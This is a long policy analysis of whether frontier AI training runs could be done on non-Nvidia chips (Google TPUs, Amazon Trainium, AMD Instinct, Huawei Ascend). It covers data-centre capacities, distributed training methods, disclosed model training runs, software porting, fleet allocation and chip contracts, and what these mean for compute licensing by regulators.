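Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, is the largest site for non-Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, with more than 600 MW of IT power. By November 2026 it had 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and Epoch AI puts its capacity at 818,000 H100e. If all of that were Trainium2, it would be about 1.2 million chips, close to the 1.4 million that Amazon had delivered in total by February. Amazon must have delivered many more Trainium2 chips since then or installed some Trainium3, and either way the whole Trainium fleet now looks well above 1.4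 million.

Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026*.

Google's largest site in Epoch AI's ranking is Pryor (North) in Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100e. The ranking gives the site's owner but not its chip type. The Google sites where Epoch AI identifies the chips use TPUs. One is in Iowa, where Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* estimates 339,000 H100e in August 2026. Two are in Nebraska, where *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100e in September and projects 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, and *Google Papillion* estimates 101,000 in October.

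Anthropic also uses Lake Mariner, a TPU site in New York State. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, its capacity rose from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e at the end of October 2026, all from v7 (Ironwood) chips. The new total equals 125,600 chips, enough for nearly 14 Ironwood pods.

This table shows how many days each site would need to finish one training run if its owner used the whole site for that run and all its chips could work together.

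| Site | Chips | H100e | Date | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 470,000 | end of 2025 | 41 | 108 | 415 |
| New Carlisle | Trainium | 818,000 | November 2026 | 24 | 62 | 238 |
| Pryor (North) | probably TPU | 637,000 | November 2026 | 31 | 80 | 306 |
| Council Bluffs (East) | TPU | 339,000 | August 2026 | 57 | 149 | 575 |
| Lake Mariner | TPU | 293,000 | October 2026 | 67 | 173 | 665 |
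| Omaha | TPU | 199,000 | September 2026 | 98 | 255 | 979 |
| Papillion | TPU | 101,000 | October 2026 | 193 | 502 | 1,929 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has enough Trainium chips for a frontier run. It could already have hosted a run the size of Grok 4 at the end of 2025, and it can now complete the central estimate in about two months. Even the high estimate, 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would take about eight months, just under the 8.6-month limit. Amazon also has a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, probably Trainium. That site would need just over 90 days for the smallest run.

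Three TPU sites are also each large enough to do the smallest run alone, and Pryor could do the central run in under 90 days. No single Google site could finish the high-estimate run within 8.6 months, unless Google trained in 8-bit arithmetic. At the same utilisation, that would cut Pryor's time to about five months.

The largest Trainium site is bigger than the largest TPU site, even though Google's fleet is several times the size of Amazon's. Amazon concentrated its chips for one customer, while Google spread its chips out. The five Google-chip sites in the table total about 1.6 million H100e, a little over a quarter of the TPUs that were probably running in September 2026. Fleet totals therefore overstate the compute available in one place much more for Google than for Amazon.

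Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs, though, are all in one metropolitan area, which a signal crosses in a fraction of a millisecond. Together they have 639,000 H100e, about as much as Pryor. Their chips range from the v4 to the v7, so Google would have to give the slower ones smaller shares of each batch. If it has connected the three sites well enough, they could do the central run in about 80 days.

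These three sites also show how uncertain the method is. Epoch AI puts each at 237 MW, but their computing capacities differ by a factor of more than three because their chips are of different ages. Satellite images show the cooling equipment but not the chips inside, so if Epoch AI has the wrong mix of TPU generations at Pryor, its capacity figure could be off by a factor of two.

It is unclear whether any AMD customer has enough chips in one place for a frontier training run. El Capitan, the best-documented Instinct installation, has about one H100e per chip and would need well over a year for the smallest run. A commercial site would need about 84,000 MI355X chips, drawing roughly 240 MW, to do that run in 90 days, and about 220,000 chips and 610 MW for the central run. Meta could build such a site under its agreement with AMD if it put enough of the chips in one place.

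The largest sites are also growing more slowly than training compute has over the long term. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Papillion held it with 80,000 H100e. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with fivefold for training compute. If both trends continued, developers would eventually have to split their largest runs between sites or let them take longer.

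### Runs split between distant sites

Epoch AI tested whether distant sites could work as one machine by analysing a hypothetical training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and each training step would take about five seconds. With links of 6 petabits per second, each exchange between sites would take about 220 milliseconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

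A 2026 run would need the 180 terabits per second estimated above, which is about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure and slightly less than the 200 that MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry. A company with Google's resources could build a link of that capacity between two of its own sites, and may already have done so.

This is a calculation, and it assumes that engineers have already solved the problems of coordinating chips within each site. Epoch AI also lists disadvantages that the 5% figure leaves out, including more points of failure, more complicated recovery and permits from several states. It expects companies to prefer single campuses and to split runs only when they can't get enough power in one place. In a real test in May 2025, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 km apart. That model is about a thirtieth of the guessed size of Mythos,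 so each exchange was about a thirtieth as large.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem easier because copies of the model exchange little data while they generate attempts at tasks, so the developer can run them wherever chips are available. As this stage takes up more of the training, less of the run depends on chips being close together.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is working on a different method that needs much less bandwidth. In the original version, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the sites to wait for one another. At each step, sites send one of the model's 24 pieces to a central program, which combines the versions from whichever sites have reported, giving more weight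 to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If a site fails, the others carry on, and it catches up when it returns.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the laboratory's announcement, estimates from simulated runs that training across eight data centres needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, against 198 for the ordinary method. The team also trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centres can provide. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation.

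In the tests, a model of 5 billion weights nearly matched ordinary training, averaging 69.8 on text benchmarks against 70.1. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found comparable results for models of up to 9 billion weights.

The new method's speed advantage depends on which older system it is compared with. According to the announcement, the new method reached 88% goodput and the old one 27% in a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. The 27% is for a system that has to stop whenever a chip fails. The paper also simulates the kind of system that Google already used for Gemini 2.5, which continues with fewer chips, and that reaches 58%. With 150,000 chips the gap is smaller still, 98% against 88%. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the failures of these large clusters, and trained on only thousands of real chips.

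The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. Training a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that the method gets closer to ordinary training as models get bigger, but nobody can be confident that this continues over four more orders of magnitude of compute. A developer planning a billion-dollar run would probably use ordinary training if it had a large enough site.

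The same experiments help show whether a developer could combine uncovered fleets. In one, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of TPU at once, with the slowest sites 18% behind the fastest. The system kept all its chips busy, and the resulting model was as good as one trained by waiting for every site. In another, they quadrupled the number of chips for half of the computation, to imitate capacity that falls idle at night, and cut the training time by 38% without loss of quality.

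The method doesn't require the sites to use the same company's chips, although the team tested it only on TPUs. If it works at frontier scale with TPUs at one site and Trainium or Instinct chips at another, preventing a 90-day run the size of Grok 4 would require the 99% coverage calculated earlier.

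## Frontier models already trained without Nvidia chips

A finished model is more direct evidence for the claim than any calculation about fleets and networks. The best evidence would be a developer's statement that it did a whole frontier training run on one family of non-Nvidia chips, along with the compute used. No developer seems to have published all of that. Google names the chips behind its leading models but not the compute. Anthropic uses three families of chips and doesn't say which it used for which model. Developers working with AMD's and Huawei's chips have disclosed more about chip counts and model sizes, but their models are far smaller than the frontier.

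### TPUs and the Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short document about how the company built and tested the model, says that Google trained it on TPUs. It lists the software as JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and ML Pathways, which coordinates work across many TPUs. Google's model cards for two earlier models, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, make almost the same statement about hardware.

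Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first of its Gemini 4 models, on 30 September 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's documentation, that Google again reports training on TPUs with JAX and ML Pathways.

None of these statements distinguishes pre-training from post-training, but "trained on TPUs" most plainly means the whole run. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google describes reinforcement learning and human-preference data as part of the model's training and makes no exception for them when it names the hardware. Google also says that the model is not a fine-tune (a lightly retrained version) of an earlier one, so it did not use TPUs only for a short final stage on a model trained on other chips.

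The hardware paragraph is generic, though. Most of it describes what TPUs are good at, and Google reuses it from card to card, so Google doesn't seem to have written it with this question in mind. It also doesn't cover work outside the training run. Gemini 3 Pro's training data included text generated by other AI models, and Google could have produced some of it on the Nvidia chips that make up most of the remaining quarter of its computing capacity. Experiments before the run could also have used those chips. A regulator who counts that work as part of the model's compute can't conclude from the card that Google needed no Nvidia chips.

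For pre-training, the evidence is better, because Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5 name the TPU generation.

Google has disclosed no compute figure for any of these models, and the Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't give the number of chips or the TPU generation. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions multiple v5p pods, which allows a rough minimum. One v5p pod running for 90 days at 30% of its 16-bit peak does about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so two pods, the fewest that "multiple" could mean, would do about 2 × 10^25, roughly as much as GPT-4 used. The true figure could easily be ten times higher, but Google has published nothing that establishes this.

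PaLM, from 2022, is the last leading Google model with full published training figures. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported in *PaLM* that they trained the 540-billion-weight model on 780 billion tokens, using 6,144 TPU v4 chips. That works out to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 0.5% of the estimate for Grok 4. They reported that the run averaged 46% of the chips' peak speed, well above the 30% assumed in the fleet comparison. Few other utilisation figures have been published for large runs on non-Nvidia chips.

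### Whether Argon counts as a frontier model

Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), presents Argon as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) reports that it matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The blogger thezvi called it a substantial advance for Google but preferred OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for his own work.

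Argon matched Astra's test scores, but Google may have used much less compute to train it, since developers differ in how efficiently they train. Argon is a frontier model trained on TPUs if "frontier" refers to capability, but its status is unknown if the term refers to compute. A regulator who wants to prevent a capability should care mostly about what a model can do.

Google has a stronger model than Argon. Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai called Gemini 4 Carbon the company's strongest model on Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, and that Carbon will go to selected cybersecurity experts before its wider release. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon. Google presumably trained Carbon on TPUs as well, but it doesn't seem to have said so.

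Other companies have trained models on Google's chips. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes how Apple trained its server model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips and a smaller model for phones on 2,048 v5p chips. Apple's example shows that a company without Google's experience with TPUs can train on rented ones, though at a scale far below the frontier. The 8,192 v4 chips equal about 2,200 H100e, or 1% of what a 90-day run the size of Grok 4 needs.

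### Trainium and the Claude models

Anthropic is the only frontier model developer known to train on large numbers of Trainium chips. It has become more specific about this in its public statements over time, but has not named a model.

In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic described its hardware only as coming from Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Both clouds rent out Nvidia chips as well as their owners' designs, so this description does little to identify the chips. In November 2024 Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner and said that it planned to train its most advanced models on Trainium. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, its group of data centres for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in operation, which Anthropic was using to build and deploy Claude. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2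 chips by the end of that year, for training and serving users.

So Anthropic almost certainly does some training on Trainium. But "training" in such announcements could mean pre-training a new model, reinforcement learning on a model that Anthropic pre-trained on other chips, or the many smaller runs that precede a release. Reinforcement learning is a likely use because it involves generating attempts at tasks, which is similar to answering users' questions. Neither company seems to have said that any particular Claude model was trained only on Trainium chips.

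Another approach is to work backwards from Anthropic's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, with a range of 35% to 70%. Trainium2 is less power-efficient than the rest of the fleet, so its share of computing capacity was lower, at about 45%. Epoch AI also notes that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

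The make-up of Anthropic's fleet can't establish which chips it trained its models on. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Trainium2 supplies about 64% of the capacity, so Anthropic must have used some Trainium chips for research or training if serving users took less than half of the fleet. At the central estimate, Anthropic could have served all its users from Trainium chips and done everything else on Nvidia chips and TPUs. Those other chips would have come to over 500,000 H100e, more than enough for a 90-day run the size of Grok 4.

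In October 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would use more TPUs, it described a strategy based on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips. If a regulator required licences only for Nvidia's chips, Anthropic would lose capacity, but it has already adapted its software to the other two platforms and wouldn't have to start porting from scratch.

Amazon's own models provide firmer evidence at a smaller scale. Amazon reported training its Nova models, released in December 2024, on first-generation Trainium chips together with Nvidia A100s and H100s. HLAT, a 2024 paper by Amazon researchers, describes training models of 7 and 70 billion weights on Trainium alone, using 4,096 first-generation chips and 1.8 trillion tokens. The larger model took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/660 of the estimate for Grok 4.

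Amazon's Indiana site has enough Trainium chips for a frontier training run, but the largest model known to have been trained on Trainium chips alone is a research project.

### Instinct

Some of the earliest large models trained on AMD chips came from LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland with thousands of MI250X chips. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen et al., 2024) describes a Finnish and English model with 34 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens using 512 of those chips. That takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

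The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its 7-billion-weight OLMo model twice, once on LUMI's AMD chips and once on Nvidia A100s, partly to check that its code worked on both. The two versions performed almost identically on the institute's tests. So with working software, the choice of chip shouldn't affect the quality of the model, though this was tested only at roughly 10^23 FLOP.

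Zyphra, an American start-up, trained its ZAYA1 model on newer hardware, using 1,024 MI300X chips and AMD's networking equipment, according to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). The model is a mixture of experts with 8.3 billion weights, of which about 760 million are active for each token. Even if Zyphra had used 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, pre-training would have taken only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Zyphra's chips equal about 1,350 H100e, or 0.6% of the number needed to complete a run the size of Grok 4 in 90 days.

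ZAYA1 is better evidence than Poro of how AMD's current products perform, because it was trained on the MI300 generation, which makes up much of today's Instinct fleet. It shows that AMD's chips, network and software work together for a complete pre-training run. But the run used 1,024 chips, so it avoided most of the problems of larger runs, such as frequent failures and communication among tens of thousands of chips.

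The companies most likely to attempt a bigger AMD run are OpenAI and Meta, and neither seems to have announced one in 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips, but warns that contracted capacity is not the same as a training run. OpenAI used Nvidia chips for Astra, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's fleet as predominantly Nvidia. Meta has used AMD chips in large numbers for serving. AMD said in 2024 that Meta was using MI300X chips to answer all live requests to its 405-billion-weight Llama model, which Meta had trained on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

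### Ascend

Huawei has published a larger run than any documented on AMD's or Amazon's chips. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), it reported training a model with 135 billion weights on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. All of the weights are active for every token, so the compute is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half of GPT-4's, 2% of Grok 4's and about four times PaLM's. This is probably the largest non-Nvidia run whose inputs are public. For a later mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, Huawei reported an average of 30% of peak speed on about 6,000 chips.

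These are Huawei's claims about chips that it sells, and nobody outside the company has checked them. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged in an analysis that Huawei had derived a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei's laboratory denied this and said that it had developed the model on Ascend chips, while acknowledging that some of the code came from open-source projects. The allegation doesn't concern Pangu Ultra, but such allegations matter for compute estimates based on a model's size, because a model built on another developer's weights needs much less compute than its size suggests.

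The experience of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is a more serious reason for doubt. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to. It ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The problems contributed to the model's delay, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for serving users. DeepSeek's engineers are among the best at getting performance out of hardware, so their failure suggests that Huawei's success depended on expertise that a customer couldn't quickly acquire.

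### What moving to another chip involves

Developers write a model's code in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. A compiler turns that code into instructions for a particular chip, using kernels, which are short, heavily tuned programs for common operations such as multiplying matrices. CUDA, Nvidia's version of this software, has had well over a decade of use. A developer who changes chips keeps most of the model code but has to replace or retune much of the software beneath it.

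The worst faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the program. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one. When Claude picks its next token, software first finds the most probable candidates. On TPUs, Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but Google's compiler moved some steps to 32-bit because the chip handles those faster. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes left the best one out of the candidates.

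Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers thought they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault. A fast, approximate compiler operation for finding the top candidates returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Users noticed worse answers for weeks before Anthropic traced the problem. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

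That happened while Anthropic was serving users, and by then it had years of experience with TPUs. A similar fault in a training run could be harder to notice, because the training process partly adapts to wrong numbers, and the only symptom might be a slightly worse model.

AMD's software was in a much worse state when the research firm SemiAnalysis tested it for training in 2024. Over about five months, its engineers hit so many bugs that they needed special software builds and direct help from AMD's teams. With that help, they got the MI300X to about 75% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and H200, although its rated speed is about 30% above the H100's. An MI300X fleet's H100e total would therefore have overstated its real training speed by a factor of about 1.75. Dividing the 30% utilisation assumed in the fleet comparison by that factor gives about 17%, just above the 14% that the Instinct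 fleet needs to finish the central run in 90 days. AMD has since done a great deal of work on its software, and Zyphra's run suggests that the gap has narrowed, so 17% is probably too low for late 2026.

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Amazon in 2024, it said that its engineers were writing kernels for Amazon's Trainium chip, contributing to Amazon's software for it, and working with Amazon's chip designers on future versions. Few customers could get that kind of access, and fewer have engineers who could use it.

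Switching from Google's TPUs to Nvidia chips can also be difficult. Yi Tay, a former Google researcher who co-founded the start-up Reka, wrote in 2024 that the Nvidia chips he rented failed much more often than he was used to at Google, and that quality varied widely between suppliers. He acknowledged that the TPUs may have seemed so reliable because of the Google team that looked after them. Part of the difficulty of switching may therefore come from leaving a familiar system, whichever chip it uses.

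Expertise remains concentrated on Nvidia, at least in public research. Air Street Press counts how often AI papers mention each kind of chip and projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of mentions in 2026, AMD for about 1% and Huawei's Ascend 910 for about 0.4%, although AMD's count has nearly doubled in a year. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% even though the chips are important to Google and Anthropic. The counts are therefore a poor guide to which chips the leading laboratories use, but they indicate which chips a newly hired engineer is likely to know.

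No frontier developer seems to have published how long it took to move its whole training system from one chip to another. The accounts above suggest that a capable team needs months with the chip designer's help, and might fail without enough of it. Most of the work is in the first move. Google doesn't need to do this work for TPUs, and Anthropic has already done much of it for both TPUs and Trainium. A regulator who relied on the difficulty of porting to make up for incomplete coverage would mainly delay the developers who still use only Nvidia chips.

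### The evidence by chip

The table lists the most capable model associated with each chip. Where that model's compute is secret, it also lists the largest well-documented one. The percentages compare each run's compute with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

| Chip | Model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | not disclosed | unknown | Strong that Google trained it on TPUs; none on the size of the run |
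| TPU | PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.5% | Strong: Google published the chip count, model size and data |
| Trainium | Claude models | not disclosed | unknown | Weak: Anthropic does some training on Trainium but names no model that used it alone |
| Trainium | HLAT 70B (2024) | about 7.6 × 10^23 | 0.15% | Strong, but only for a research model |
| Instinct | Poro 34B (2024) | about 2 × 10^23 | 0.04% | Strong, but at a tiny scale and on an older chip |
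| Ascend | Pangu Ultra (2025) | about 1.1 × 10^25 | 2% | Moderate: Huawei's own report, with no independent check |

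## Who can use these fleets, and which rules reach their owners

A fleet total includes chips that the owner has rented to customers or needs for its own products. The share that one developer can use for a training run depends on how the owner divides its chips and what it would lose by reallocating them for a few months.

### How Google divides its chips

Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and Google expects just over half to go there in 2026. It is unclear whether these figures refer to chips, money or electricity. Google Cloud rents computing to other businesses, but it also runs Gemini for business customers, so Google DeepMind's models use part of Cloud's share as well as part of the rest.

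Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models take 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. It estimates that about 3.4 million H100e of Google's chips, TPUs and Nvidia's together, were running at the end of 2025. Those figures imply this split:

| Use | H100e running, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outside cloud customers and other companies' models | 1.1 million |
| Gemini for business customers | 0.6 million |
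| DeepMind's research, and Gemini in consumer products | 1.0 million |
| Other internal uses, such as advertising | 0.7 million |

DeepMind's total is the sum of the two middle rows, about 1.6 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI slightly ahead at 1.7 million, but the two intervals overlap so much that either could have had the larger total.

The two guessed shares are the weakest part of the estimate. Some outside evidence suggests that DeepMind's share is large. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research, not far below the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that estimate hard to reconcile with an even split between cloud and everything else, because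 it would leave little compute for Google's other internal uses.

If DeepMind has the same mix of chips as the rest of Google, about 1.2 million of its H100e are TPUs. DeepMind probably relies on TPUs more than the rest of Google does. Even 1.2 million is about twice what the central run for late 2026 (1.3 × 10^27 FLOP) needs over 90 days. The high run would occupy all of them for about five and a half months, leaving none for research or users.

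The same calculation gives tighter results for the other two fleets. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.7 million. Roughly 540,000 of that was Trainium2, more than half of Amazon's total Trainium2 capacity. Anthropic would have needed all of those Trainium2 chips for 94 days to complete the central run.

Meta owned the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s in AMD's Instinct chips, over a third of the Instinct fleet. Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of Meta's chips were running, or about 340,000 H100e. Together, those running chips could do a run the size of Grok 4 in about 58 days and the central run in about five months. But Meta's AI laboratory gets only about half of the company's compute, and half of the running Instinct chips could not finish even the Grok 4-sized run in 90 days. The Instinct fleet as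 a whole passed the central test by a factor of about two, so it is doubtful that any single owner passed it at the end of 2025.

### Experiments and final runs

Most of a laboratory's research compute never goes into a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of their final runs.

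| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each released model's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

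The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run cost is a guess about one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the final runs' share of the total to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so they draw no conclusion.

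On the assumptions of the fleet comparison, the central run takes 51 million H100e-days (one H100e-day is one H100e working for one day). Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research at the end of 2025, which would supply 365 million H100e-days a year. On that estimate, the central run would use 14% of a year's research compute, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found, so DeepMind could have done it without unusual sacrifices. The high run would use 54% and displace most of a year's experiments.

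Anthropic has less spare compute. It spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so a fair guess is that this work used at least 600,000 H100e at the end of that year. The central run would take up to 23% of a year's work on 600,000 H100e, about the same as MiniMax's share.

The requirement would be much larger if a developer also had to do the experiments on uncovered chips. A central run and everything leading up to it would occupy 1.45 million H100e for a year at OpenAI's ratio, or about 610,000 at MiniMax's. The TPU fleet is big enough in both cases, but the Trainium2 fleet, at 0.94 million H100e, is big enough only at MiniMax's ratio.

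A developer probably wouldn't have to do this, however, because most experiments are small. A regulator who reserves licences for very large runs would have no reason to refuse the experiments, and under usage reporting each one would stay below the threshold. The developer could do its research openly on Nvidia chips and move only the final run to TPUs. The larger requirement applies only if the rules limit a company's total research compute, or if the developer wants to hide the whole project.

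### Moving chips from other work

Google decides every quarter which users will get fewer chips than they want. Constellation Research reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai gives frontier model development first priority.

If DeepMind needed more compute, the easiest source would be the 0.7 million H100e in other internal uses, although some of those uses support Google's advertising revenue. The 1.1 million H100e serving outside customers would be harder to take back. Google Cloud has a $514 billion backlog, mostly cloud agreements, and breaking agreements on that scale would damage the business that pays for the chips.

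Google can also rent replacements. Ashkenazi said in July that the company would use more outside capacity as a "bridging strategy" while it built its own. In one such deal, according to Epoch AI, Google rents 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of a three-year rental in August 2025.

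This gives a rough cost for temporarily reassigning chips. The central run needs 563,000 H100e for 90 days, or 1.2 billion H100e-hours. Renting that capacity at SpaceX's price would cost about $5.5 billion, or $2.1 billion for a run the size of Grok 4. The $5.5 billion is under 3% of Google's planned capital spending for 2026. The estimate assumes that someone has that many chips to rent out, and 563,000 H100e is twice the size of the SpaceX deal. If Google instead moved its own newest TPUs from less valuable work, owning and running them would cost under $1 per H100e-hour, or at most $1.2 billion, plus whatever that work would have earned.

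The rented chips in this example are Nvidia's. If Nvidia's chips had a licensing feature and TPUs didn't, Google could use the Nvidia chips to answer customers' requests, which no regulator would object to, and free its TPUs for a training run that a regulator would have refused.

Anthropic would lose more by interrupting its other work. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so taking chips away from users would have cost it sales. It has also rented capacity to avoid this. Since May it has paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. As far as is known, all the hardware it rents there is Nvidia's.

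So the owners could reassign the chips, at a cost of perhaps one to six billion dollars for the central run. That would be a large expense for a secret project but a modest one for a commercial product. The estimate doesn't account for the possibility that chips serving users are at sites too small or too poorly connected to join a large run.

### Contracts that change who has access

Until 2025, Google and Anthropic were the only leading developers with large amounts of non-Nvidia hardware suited to training. Several contracts are changing that.

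| User | Chip | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google TPU | up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | during 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google TPU, with Broadcom | several GW | over several years |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | several GW | 1 GW by the end of 2026, the rest over several years |
| OpenAI | AMD MI450 | 6 GW | first GW in the second half of 2026 |
| Meta | AMD, including a custom MI450 | 6 GW | first GW in the second half of 2026 |
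| Oracle | AMD MI450 | 50,000 chips at first | from the third quarter of 2026 |

Anthropic and Google announced the first of these in October 2025, and AMD and OpenAI announced theirs the same month. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's later agreements with Google and Amazon, from April 2026. *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, a summary by the engineers' association IEEE ComSoc, is the source for the Oracle order and the timing for Meta. These are targets, and it's unclear how much of the capacity was running by the end of 2026.

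By Epoch AI's efficiency figures, a gigawatt of Trainium2 equals about 750,000 H100e and a gigawatt of TPUs about 1 million. A gigawatt of AMD's MI355X works out to about 900,000, and newer chips should do better. Each of the first gigawatts in the table could therefore do the central run in 50 to 70 days, if its owner put the chips close enough together and didn't use them for anything else. At the MI355X's speed, Oracle's first 50,000 chips would equal about 130,000 H100e, or 60% of what a Grok 4-sized run would need to finish in 90 days, though the MI450 will be faster.

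The OpenAI contract matters most for the claim because OpenAI has trained its leading models on Nvidia chips but has also agreed to use Trainium. Once the Trainium chips are running and OpenAI's engineers have ported its code to them, a licence requirement on Nvidia's products alone would leave OpenAI with another way to train. Of the five laboratories whose compute Epoch AI tracks, only SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) seems to have no large supply of non-Nvidia chips.

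Google has also begun selling TPUs outright. Ashkenazi said Google delivered the first systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. She expected sales to stay small that year and most of the revenue to come in 2027. According to IEEE ComSoc, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian said others can rent TPUs in Google's cloud, buy systems for their own buildings, as Anthropic does, or go through a cloud company that Google set up with the investment firm Blackstone.

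Google hasn't said how many TPUs it will sell. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecasts sales of 0.3 GW in the second half of 2026, 3.2 GW in 2027 and 4.2 GW in 2028. At a million H100e per gigawatt, the 2026 sales would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4, and the three-year total would roughly equal all the TPUs Broadcom had delivered by September 2026. The business is less than a year old, so the forecast could easily be wrong by half.

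### The objection that everyone knows the owners

Google is known to own most TPUs, and Amazon the Trainium fleet. Both are large American companies with lawyers, auditors and offices in Washington. A government that wants to know about a training run at Google can require the company to report it and can punish its managers for lying.

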